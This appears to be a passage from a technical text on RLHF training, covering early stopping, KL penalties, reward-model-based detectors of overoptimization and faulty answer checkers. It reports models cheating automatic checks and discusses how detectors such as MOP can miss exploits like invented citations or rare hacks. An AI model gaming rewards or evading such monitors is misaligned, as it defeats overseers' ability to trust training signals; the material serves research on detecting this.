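A plateau can hide a change in behaviour. *Countdown-Code* (2026) trained models on programming tasks where they could cheat the automatic check, and recorded the true reward separately. Cheating began as the true reward levelled off in two models and as it fell in two others. A rule triggered by a fall in true reward could detect the change in the second pair, but would respond to it in the first pair only by chance. The tasks had checkable answers and no learned reward model, so the results show that this pattern is possible,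 but not how common it is in RLHF.

### Halting at the first fall or training on

A single drop in score is weak evidence that a run has stopped improving. Suppose a run's true win rate rises by 1 point between checkpoints, and the team scores each checkpoint on a different set of 500 prompts. The measured win rate will still fall from one checkpoint to the next 38% of the time. If the checkpoints share the same prompts and their results have a correlation of ρ = 0.8, it will fall 24% of the time. A team that stops at the first drop will therefore often abandon a run that is still improving.

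In the three-response example, the ordinary-gradient run spends a long time near the policy that always answers B, with a gold reward of about 1. Stopping on this plateau is a mistake that loses half of the possible gold reward if C is worth 2, but it is the best decision available if C is worth −2. The evaluation score looks the same in both cases until C becomes common.

Finishing the run and choosing a checkpoint afterwards avoids having to decide when to stop, but it uses more compute. In the security-agent experiment, the selected checkpoint came from step 300 of 1,000, so 70% of that run's training came after it. In the simulator, when nothing stopped the jobs early, 34.5% of all computing time came after a job's peak. However, the team can rescore every checkpoint on the same prompts with a different judge, and average neighbouring scores so that one lucky score does not determine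 the choice. It can also discard a selection signal that turns out to have failed, which is impossible if the signal has already ended the run.

The extra freedom makes it easier to choose whichever criterion favours a preferred checkpoint. The security-agent researchers limited this by ranking their criteria. Success within 20 rounds came first, success within 60 rounds broke ties, and held-out success at step 1,000 broke any remaining ties. The last criterion favours a reward function under which the policy deteriorates less with further training, even though the team keeps an earlier checkpoint.

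A team can use a halting rule to decide when to end a run and a separate comparison to decide which checkpoint to keep. Saving the optimizer's state along with the policy makes a strict halting rule less risky, because the team can resume a run it halted by mistake. Human ratings are too slow to trigger a halt in most runs, but the team can use them to choose among the two or three checkpoints that rank highest on faster signals. The team could check a signal computed from the reward model's internal representations more often, since that signal needs no ratings.

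A checkpoint from the middle of a long run also differs from the end of a shorter one. Stiennon and colleagues followed common practice and lowered the learning rate steadily over a run of a million episodes. A policy saved halfway has trained only at the higher rates, without the small final steps. If the evaluation peaks halfway, a new run planned to end there might produce a better policy than the saved checkpoint. But its KL and the point where its gold score peaks could also differ, so the team would have to evaluate the new run as well.

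## Stopping on a signal from the reward model's internal representations

Before a reward model scores a response, it computes a vector, or list of numbers, that represents the response. Two responses with the same score can have very different vectors, so an exploit that can't be detected from the score may be detectable from the vectors. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) built a reward model whose vectors are meant to make exploits detectable, and used them to decide when to stop a run.

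### A reward model with an information bottleneck

An ordinary reward model can store anything about a response that helps it fit its training comparisons. Miao and colleagues penalize their model, InfoRM, for storing information. Its encoder, a language model with an extra output layer, gives each response a mean and a variance for each of 128 or 256 numbers. The model draws a latent vector s from those normal distributions, and a small network turns s into a score. Training minimizes

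−ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) + κ·(K_chosen + K_rejected)

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. K is the KL divergence between a response's latent distribution and a standard normal distribution, so a response that leaves no trace in s costs nothing. (Miao and colleagues call the coefficient β, but it has nothing to do with the KL penalty on the policy.) A latent number with mean m and variance v contributes

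½·(m² + v − 1 − ln v)

Suppose one latent number encodes whether an answer contains a list, with a mean of 1 if it does, −1 if it doesn't, and a variance of 1. It adds 0.5 to K for each response, so with κ = 0.1 it adds 0.1 to the loss on each pair of responses. Storing this feature lowers the total loss only if it reduces the average preference loss by more than 0.1. For comparison, a model that gives every response the same score has a preference loss of 0.69.

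The bottleneck removes features that barely help predict annotators' choices, but it can keep a misleading feature that predicts them well. If annotators usually chose the longer answer, the bottleneck could still keep length. In practice, policies trained on InfoRM wrote much shorter answers than policies trained on an ordinary reward model. For reward models built on Llama2-7B, accuracy on held-out helpfulness comparisons was 73.7% with the bottleneck and 73.6% without. On RewardBench, whose comparisons come from other sources, it was 68.7% with the bottleneck and 64.9% without.

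### Overoptimized responses as outliers

Miao and colleagues trained policies from four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They had GPT-4 label a response as hacked if it was highly repetitive, refused a harmless request or strayed far from the question. Across 15 prompt datasets, most hacked responses were far from the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model's responses in InfoRM's latent space, while the policy's other responses stayed close to the SFT model's. Outliers in an ordinary reward model's latent space were not a reliable sign of hacking, so a team that wants to use this signal has to train a reward model with a bottleneck.

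The researchers argue that the bottleneck leaves a compact space that mainly represents what matters for preferences, so responses that depart from those preferences stand out. They cite similar uses of bottlenecks to detect anomalies in other fields. This plausibly explains the pattern, but it doesn't prove that every exploit will be an outlier.

### Computing the MOP statistic

The Mahalanobis outlier probability, or MOP, is the share of the policy's responses that would be very unusual for the SFT model. The calculation has five steps:

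1. Generate responses from the SFT model and the current policy, and compute their latent vectors with InfoRM. Miao and colleagues also apply a mapping that preserves differences between nearby vectors.
2. Compute the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the SFT vectors, leaving out extreme ones so that the rest are roughly normally distributed.
3. For each policy response, compute the squared Mahalanobis distance, d² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ). This measures distance relative to how much the SFT vectors vary in each direction.
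4. Compute p, the probability that a chi-squared variable with as many degrees of freedom as the vector has dimensions exceeds d².
5. Count the responses with p below a significance level α, such as 0.01, and divide by the total.

Suppose the latent vectors have two dimensions, so p = exp(−d²/2), and the SFT vectors have a mean of zero and standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. A response at (2, 0) has d² = 4 and p = 0.14, so it is not an outlier. A response at (0.5, 0.8) is closer to the mean in Euclidean distance, but it has d² = 0.25 + 16 = 16.25 and p = 0.0003, because SFT responses hardly vary in the second dimension. In InfoRM's latent space, Mahalanobis distance clearly separated hacked responses from normal ones, while Euclidean distance left them heavily mixed.

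A policy identical to the SFT model should have an MOP of about 1% at α = 0.01. With 500 responses the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, so a rise to 5% would be unmistakable. But leaving out extreme SFT vectors makes Σ smaller, which can raise the starting value above 1%, so a team should measure it on fresh SFT responses.

In the experiments, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply. A low value doesn't show that a policy is good, since the SFT model also has a low value before RL training. When Miao and colleagues used MOP to choose κ, every setting of 0.1 or higher avoided the late rise. They chose 0.1 because stronger compression might discard useful information, and MOP does not measure that loss.

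### The stopping experiment

Miao and colleagues ran the stopping experiment on Llama2-7B, fine-tuned on ShareGPT conversations. They trained it with PPO against an ordinary reward model fitted to Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. To decide when to stop, they used MOP values computed from the latent vectors, not the scores, of a second reward model, InfoRM.

GPT-4 compared the resulting policies with the SFT model on prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions, and from Anthropic's helpfulness dataset. On both, early stopping with MOP produced a policy with a higher win rate than either ordinary training without early stopping or training with a KL penalty. The win rates appear only in a bar chart without numerical values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

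Miao and colleagues do not state the MOP value that triggered the stop or how they chose it. The 0.01 level determines whether one response counts as an outlier, not how many outliers should end a run. This description is not enough for another team to reproduce the stopping rule.

An earlier paper by Miao, Zhang and colleagues, *InfoRM* (2024), does specify a stopping rule, but for a different statistic, the cluster separation index. To compute it, they group the policy's latent vectors into clusters, multiply the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest SFT response by the number of responses in the cluster, and add the results. They stop training when the index changes by more than ten times its average previous change, a limit they set empirically. But if the index rises by the same amount at every evaluation, the rule never stops the run, however far the policy drifts.

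The index jumped between steps 600 and 700 of a run on the ordinary reward model, so a stopping rule based on it could work when outliers appear suddenly. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that detection requires generating responses to test prompts and lags behind the problem. Because of this lag, the rule returns the model from before the stop.

### Whether the comparison with the KL penalty was fair

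Miao and colleagues tried eight KL coefficients between 0.0001 and 1.0 and chose the best by hand. That is a reasonable search, but without knowing the MOP threshold or how they set it, readers can't tell whether they tuned both methods equally carefully.

The choice of coefficient matters a lot. In the 2024 experiments, which used the similar Vicuna-7B model, GPT-4 compared policies trained on an ordinary reward model with one trained on InfoRM. The table gives the ordinary policies' share of wins, counting ties as half:

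| KL coefficient | Anthropic-Helpful | AlpacaFarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 28.8% | 39.2% |
| 0.0001 | 30.8% | 40.6% |
| 0.001 | 35.3% | 43.9% |
| 0.01 | 30.9% | 39.5% |
| 0.05 | 25.7% | 38.4% |
| 0.1 | 24.6% | 38.8% |

A coefficient of 0.001 did better than no penalty, but 0.05 and 0.1 did worse. With the coefficient at 0.001, doubling the learning rate reduced the share on Anthropic-Helpful from 35.3% to 28.9%. The 2025 search included 0.001 but nothing between it and 0.0001, so it could have missed a better value.

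The description of the stopping experiment omits the policies' KL from the reference and the number of random seeds. In OpenAI's 2022 experiments, penalized and stopped runs had the same gold reward at equal KL. If that also held here, a well-chosen penalty should have matched a well-chosen stopping point. Stopping may have done better because the search missed the best penalty coefficient, because the OpenAI result doesn't apply to these models, or by chance.

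The experiment also did not compare MOP with simpler stopping rules. With the ordinary reward model, GPT-4 win rates fell markedly late in training, so a run stopped after a fixed number of steps or at a KL limit might also have beaten the finished run. The results therefore show that stopping early helped, but not that MOP gave a better stopping point than a simpler rule would have.

Miao and colleagues used the same version of GPT-4 to label hacked responses and to judge AlpacaFarm outputs. They used the labels as evidence that outliers indicate hacking, and the judgments as evidence that stopping on outliers improves the policy. If GPT-4 overlooks a kind of exploit, such as a confident false claim, neither test would detect it. Human ratings of the checkpoints before and after the rise in MOP would be a more independent test.

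Miao and colleagues also used Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during training. With InfoRM as the reward model and Llama2-7B as the policy, this penalty won 57.0% of comparisons with a KL penalty on Anthropic-Helpful and lost 13.0%. On Anthropic-Harmless, it won 30.0% and lost 24.2%. A policy trained to keep this distance small will tend to have a low MOP, so a low MOP is then weaker evidence that the policy isn't exploiting the reward model.

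### Energy loss in the policy's final layer

Another internal signal comes from the policy itself and doesn't need a special reward model. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the energy loss at each token as the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering the policy's final layer, minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it. The energy loss of a response is the average over its tokens.

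Energy loss rose gradually during PPO in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and it rose more for responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked. Miao and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, higher energy loss lowers an upper bound on how much information a response carries about its prompt. This leaves less room for relevance, but the responses may already have been well below the bound.

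The researchers tested energy loss as a penalty, not as a stopping rule. They subtracted from the reward a multiple of the absolute difference between the policy's energy loss and the SFT model's on the same prompt. With Llama3-8B on AlpacaFarm, this method won 51% of GPT-4-judged comparisons against PPO with a KL penalty and lost 20%. On Anthropic-Helpful, it won 59% and lost 11%. The researchers also checked GPT-4's judgments with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and human evaluators.

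These results suggest that energy loss is related to overoptimization, but they don't provide a threshold for stopping. Energy loss rises throughout ordinary PPO training, so a team would have to decide how large a rise is excessive, and the right limit could differ between models.

### Missed exploits and false alarms

GPT-4's criteria for hacked responses describe visibly odd text, but other exploits can look normal. Wang and colleagues note that a flawed evaluator may give a valid proof and a fabricated argument the same score. If annotators couldn't tell real citations from invented ones, the distinction wouldn't help InfoRM predict their choices, so the bottleneck would tend to discard it. Responses with invented citations could then have the same latent vectors as good answers, and MOP would stay low.

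MOP can also miss a large change in a single feature. Suppose the latent vectors of all responses shift by three standard deviations in one direction and are otherwise unchanged. At α = 0.01, about 55% of responses would count as outliers with two dimensions, but only about 4% with 128, because ordinary variation in the other 127 dimensions hides the shift. The number of dimensions left after the mapping in the first step determines which case is closer to the published experiments.

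Rare exploits are also hard to detect. If one response in 200 is an obvious exploit, MOP rises from 1% to about 1.5%, an increase of roughly one standard error with 500 responses. A loss of variety can lower MOP, since a policy whose latent vectors are all close to the SFT mean has no outliers.

False alarms are possible because training is supposed to change the policy. If the SFT model usually complied with dangerous requests and the policy learned to refuse them, its refusals could be outliers, and the rule might stop the run because of an improvement. More generally, InfoRM computes the score from the latent vector, so a policy cannot raise its score without changing the latent vectors of its responses. If the score is linear in the vector, as Miao and colleagues assume in their theoretical analysis, a response that scores z standard deviations above the SFT mean has a Mahalanobis distance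 of at least z. With two dimensions, every response that scores more than about 3.03 standard deviations above the mean is an outlier, whether or not people like it. With 128 dimensions, the limit is about 13 standard deviations, which leaves more room for both improvement and exploits.

Unlike an average KL, MOP identifies individual responses as outliers. A team can therefore pause training when MOP rises, read the outliers, and resume if they are good answers.

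## Reasoning models trained without a KL penalty

The stopping signals described so far are proxies for a gold reward that is impractical to measure. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answer directly. Developers of reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, therefore train on the result of this check instead of a learned reward model's score. Several teams that did this in 2025 set the penalty coefficient β to zero.

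### A program in place of the reward model

In *DAPO*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe an open training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, which they tested on Qwen2.5-32B. The reward is 1 if the model's final answer is equivalent to the known one and −1 otherwise. Programs compare formulas unreliably, so the team rewrote its problems to have whole-number answers. For example, one problem originally had the answer 11 − 2√6. The new version gives the form k − m√n and asks for k + m + n, which is 19.

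*Magistral* (Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the French company Mistral trained its first reasoning models. An answer in the required format earns 0.1 points, plus another 0.9 if it is correct. Code counts as correct only if it passes all 20 tests drawn for that problem.

Both teams used variants of GRPO, which has no value function. The policy answers each problem several times, and an answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Yu and colleagues divide this difference by the group's standard deviation. If 4 of 16 answers are right, with rewards of 1 and −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.87. After the division, right answers have an advantage of 1.73 and wrong ones −0.58. If all 16 are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero, so both teams drop such groups.

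With a reward of 1 for accepted answers and 0 for the rest, the tilted policy multiplies the odds of an accepted answer by exp(1/β) and leaves the relative probabilities of the accepted answers unchanged. As β goes to zero, it approaches the reference policy restricted to accepted answers, and its KL divergence from the reference policy approaches ln(1/p), where p is the reference policy's success rate. For a problem that the reference policy solves 1% of the time, that limit is only 4.61 nats.

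### Why the two teams dropped the penalty

Yu and colleagues say that the KL penalty is unnecessary when training for long reasoning, because the policy can move far from its starting point, whereas RLHF tries to change a model's behaviour without moving it far. Rastogi and colleagues say that the policy diverges substantially under GRPO even with the penalty, and that keeping a copy of the reference policy takes more computing time than it is worth. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) explains that the reference policy needs no training but still has to process every generated response in full.

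A reliable reward is a better argument for β = 0 than the distance a policy moves, since moving a long way doesn't show that the movement is harmless. Yu and colleagues chose a rule-based reward because learned reward models are prone to exploitation. If higher reward always means more correct answers, the penalty has less to protect against.

Neither paper measures the effect of removing the penalty. Yu and colleagues raised their score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 30 to 50 by adding five changes to GRPO one at a time, but dropping the penalty was not one of them. Rastogi and colleagues say that a KL penalty mainly hindered training, but they give no figures.

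*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that a policy without the penalty may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. Mistral had a milder problem in its early runs, where responses mixed English, Chinese and Russian. The text was coherent, and an answer checker would not penalize the mixing. The team translated 10% of its English problems into six other languages and gave 0.1 points when the problem, the working and the answer were all in the same language. This largely stopped the mixing without restricting other changes to the policy.

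### What limits the updates instead

Without a penalty, the main limit on each update is PPO's clipping, usually set at 20% in both directions. With these limits, Yu and colleagues found that their policy soon gave nearly identical answers to the same problem, because a token with a probability of 0.01 could rise only to 0.012 in one batch, while a token at 0.9 was effectively unrestricted. They raised the upper limit to 28% and kept the lower one at 20%.

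Clipping controls how fast the policy drifts but not how far it drifts overall. If every batch raised a token's probability by the most that clipping allows, 16 batches would raise it from 0.01 to 0.18 with a 20% limit and to 0.52 with a 28% limit.

Mistral's team adjusted the upper limit by hand, between 26% and 28%, to keep the entropy of the answers stable. They had also tried an entropy bonus, but with the same coefficient, entropy fell when they trained on mathematics alone and rose too much when they added code. They took one gradient step per batch. In a synchronous system, clipping would then never take effect, but their system generates answers while training continues, so some tokens come from slightly older versions of the policy and their ratios are not exactly 1.

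### Length of the run and choice of checkpoint

Yu and colleagues tracked response length together with validation accuracy to tell whether a run was deteriorating. Length alone was a poor guide because it could stall or fall for long periods. The final training reward often correlated little with validation accuracy, which they attribute to overfitting. They give no rule for ending the run or choosing the final checkpoint. Their main result is a score of 50 on AIME 2024, the same problems they tracked during training, so the score includes some selection bias if they chose the checkpoint that scored best on them.

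Mistral trained its larger model, Magistral Medium, in stages. The team introduced harder problems as the model improved, and twice raised the length at which the length penalty began, from 16,000 to 24,000 and then 32,000 tokens, so that responses would keep growing. The report has no stopping rule for this run either. The team first fine-tuned the smaller model on the larger model's answers, then started reinforcement learning from the checkpoint that did best on AIME 2024. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 5.3 points on AIME 2024 and 7.2 on AIME 2025. The AIME 2025 gain is the better estimate, because the team had used AIME 2024 scores to select the starting checkpoint.

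Validation accuracy is a much better stopping signal here than a reward model's score on new prompts. If a program checks answers correctly, the score it gives on new problems is the gold reward for that task, so a team can use ordinary early stopping.

### Comparisons of penalty and no penalty

Whether a KL penalty helps in a test can depend on how the program applies it. If K1, the plain log-ratio, is put in the loss, the penalty only adds noise. Shah and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-7B trained this way with β = 0.05 performed about as well as it did with no penalty. A team that tried only this version could wrongly conclude that KL penalties don't work.

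GRPO puts a different estimator, K3, in the loss. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that, when the samples come from the current policy, its gradient is that of KL(π_ref ‖ π), with the two distributions in the opposite order from the usual penalty. The optimum for one choice among several responses is then

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

where λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. In the three-response example with β = 0.5, this policy answers C 71% of the time and is 2.66 nats from the reference policy in the usual measure. The tilted policy at the same β answers C 20% of the time, at 0.80 nats. (GRPO's division by the standard deviation would change the numbers again.)

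After 250 steps at β = 0.05, Shah and colleagues found that using the K1 estimator in the reward did better than using K3 in the loss. The average relative gain for Qwen2.5-7B was 6% on mathematics and 19% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gains were 16% and 4%. With either method, smaller values of β gave higher accuracy, so the penalty held back learning in these runs. But they only tested values from 0.05 to 1, so the results don't show whether a much weaker penalty would also have reduced accuracy.

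The penalty was useful when training ran well ahead of generation. Shah and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on arithmetic puzzles at asynchrony levels of 5, 10 and 20, with higher levels using samples from older versions of the policy. With β = 0.005, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss each stabilized training in cases where it was unstable without a penalty. This is consistent with Mistral's experience, because Rastogi and colleagues limited the number of answers in progress to twice the batch size, which kept their samples fairly recent.

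These experiments compared runs of a fixed length and used an automatic check that the researchers treated as correct. A checkpoint from an unpenalized run, saved at its validation peak before training became unstable, might have matched the penalized run.

### RL's Razor: how far an unpenalized policy moves

Even without a penalty, reinforcement learning may tend to find solutions close to the starting model. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, science questions and tool use, using either GRPO at β = 0 or supervised fine-tuning on the same prompts. They tried dozens of hyperparameter settings and tested each model on unrelated benchmarks. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy on the new tasks and left the unrelated benchmark scores nearly unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but lowered those scores much more, especially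 after training on mathematics.

To find out why, they built a small test with images. A network first learned to classify clothes and to label handwritten digits, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at classifying clothes. This forgetting followed a single curve when plotted against KL from the original network, whichever training method they used:

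| Measure of change | Share of the variation in forgetting it explains (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL(original ‖ trained) | 0.96 |
| KL(trained ‖ original), the direction used in KL penalties | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance | 0.80 |
| Best measure of weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.52–0.55 |

Lambert notes that, surprisingly, KL measured on the new task's inputs predicted losses on the old task. For language models, the R² was lower, at 0.71.

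Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the smaller KL to training on the policy's own samples. Training only on the policy's correct answers, with no negative examples, gave results like GRPO's, while a method that used negative examples but no fresh samples from the policy behaved like supervised fine-tuning. In the digit task, they also calculated the correct labelling closest to the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which suggests that the final distribution matters more than the algorithm.

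They also prove that, with a right-or-wrong reward, policy-gradient training converges to the always-correct policy with the smallest KL divergence from the starting policy. The proof treats training as a series of nearly exact projections and assumes a family of policies that neural networks generally don't satisfy. Suppose, for example, that the reference policy gives one correct answer 40% of the time, another correct answer 10%, and a wrong answer 50%. The nearest always-correct policy gives the two correct answers 80% and 20% of the time. Its KL divergence from the reference is 0.69 nats, and the tabular natural gradient approaches this policy.

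The ordinary gradient favours answers that are already common. By the time training reaches 99% accuracy, the model gives the first answer 96% of the time and the second 3%. Its KL is 0.76 nats, compared with a minimum of 0.64 for that accuracy. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that all use the second answer would end at 2.30 nats. The ordinary gradient therefore doesn't reach the minimum KL, but it gets much closer than fine-tuning on arbitrary examples can.

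Other evidence for the link between KL and forgetting is weaker. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that GRPO moved models less than supervised fine-tuning and caused less forgetting. But across its models, methods and datasets, the correlation between KL and the drop on other tasks was only 0.52, so a linear fit would explain 27% of the variation. The paper estimated KL from 100 examples, and noise may be part of the reason the correlation was weaker. Mistral's results also show that a policy can change a lot without obvious forgetting. Rastogi and colleagues say that their policies diverged substantially, yet Magistral Medium's instruction-following score rose slightly, from 86.8 to 87.4. Its scores on most image benchmarks also held steady or improved, although it was trained on text alone.

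The digit experiment is encouraging for early stopping. Shenfeld and colleagues included checkpoints from the middle of training, and one of their methods was GRPO with a KL penalty. If forgetting depends only on KL from the starting model, a stopped policy should forget about as much as a penalized one at the same KL. A team could then set a KL limit using only prompts from the new task. But the razor compares solutions to the same task, and even the nearest solution may be far from the starting model. A long run on hard problems can still move far, and stopping on validation accuracy alone doesn't limit KL.

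### Resetting the reference policy

Some teams keep the penalty but update the reference policy during training. One way is to replace it with the current policy, which resets the penalty to zero. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this at regular intervals while rewarding shorter reasoning. A policy that changes too quickly can learn to stop early and forget how to reason, so the penalty keeps the change between resets small, though it doesn't limit the total change. Mistral's team tried using a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference, which updates it continuously, but found it simpler to adjust the clipping.

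Resets change the meaning of a KL budget. If training converges before each reset, the first round multiplies the reference probabilities by exp(r/β), the second multiplies the result by exp(r/β) again, and so on. After i rounds the policy is

π_i(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(i·r(y)/β)

which is the tilted policy for β/i. The table shows three rounds in the three-response example, with β = 0.5 throughout and C as an exploit worth −2.

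| Round | KL from the latest reference (nats) | KL from the original (nats) | Probability of C | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 20% | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.12 | 73% | −1.20 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 4.28 | 95% | −1.86 |

KL measured only from the latest reference would stay within a budget of 0.80 nats every time, and would even fall. To limit the total drift, a team has to keep the original model and measure the KL from it. This can take less compute than a penalty, because an occasional sample of responses is enough.

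The formula suggests that a team could skip the resets and lower β to β/i in round i. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) tested this with a learned reward model. The falling β did notably better than a fixed one, but worse than resets. Resets also beat a smaller β used from the start. If every round had converged, resets and the falling β would have produced the same policy, so some rounds must have stopped short of their optimum, and the result depended on the path training took. The paper's explanation is that a reset keeps the policy near a region where the reward model worked well in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty around the original model does not.

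Shah and colleagues add that, according to earlier work on asynchronous training, regular resets can close the performance gap between penalized and unpenalized runs. A penalty with frequent resets limits how fast the policy changes, much as clipping does.

### When the checker is wrong

Programs that check answers make mistakes too. Rastogi and colleagues removed math problems where most of a strong model's answers agreed with each other but not with the official solution, because the official solution was then more likely to be wrong. When no solution to a programming problem passed a test, they changed the test's expected result to the solutions' most common output. These repairs probably remove many errors, but they can also turn a common mistake into the official answer.

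*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses training with a faulty checker, assuming exact gradients and a fixed penalty. A KL penalty limits how far the policy moves but not in which direction, because the penalty is the same whether an accepted answer is correct or an exploit. It guarantees few exploits only if they are rare under the reference policy and the KL is small. For example, if the reference policy exploits the checker once in 1,000 answers, the rate can rise to at most 0.8% at a KL of 0.01 nats, but to 22% at 1 nat.

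The preference for nearby solutions doesn't remove exploits either. If the reference policy solves a problem 10% of the time and produces an exploit that passes the checker 1% of the time, then 9% of the answers from the nearest policy that always passes are exploits. On a harder problem, which the reference policy solves only 0.1% of the time, that share is 91%. The ordinary gradient raises it further, because it favours whichever kind of accepted answer starts out more common.

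The same paper considers a penalty that holds the ratio between two accepted answers at its original value. This would prevent an exploit from displacing a correct answer that was initially more common. But the checker accepts both answers, so its verdict doesn't show which is correct. If the exploit was initially more common, the penalty would help preserve its lead.

Validation accuracy is no longer reliable in these cases, because the same checker accepts the same exploits on new problems. A team needs a separate measure of the true reward, such as hidden tests or human review of a sample of answers. The Countdown-Code experiments had such a measure.

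### Which results apply to learned reward models

The results on resets and the placement of the KL estimate come from the KL term, so they apply with any source of reward. A team comparing β = 0 with β = 0.05 in RLHF should first check that its penalty has the intended gradient, and should state which reference policy its KL values are measured against.

The case for β = 0 is harder to transfer to learned reward models. A checker's reward can't increase once the policy solves every problem, but a learned reward model usually scores some unusual response higher still, so overoptimization can continue. Shah and colleagues found higher accuracy with weaker penalties, but that result may not transfer either, because accuracy was also the reward in their runs.

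The link between KL and forgetting may carry over to graded rewards, since it concerns skills that the reward doesn't measure. The proof about the nearest solution doesn't carry over, because it requires a right-or-wrong reward. With graded rewards, even the natural gradient moves past the nearest good policy toward the single highest-scoring response.

OpenAI's 2022 experiments used learned reward models, so they are better evidence for dropping the KL penalty in RLHF than the reasoning recipes. But a team that drops the penalty still has to decide when to stop training without a program that can check the answers.
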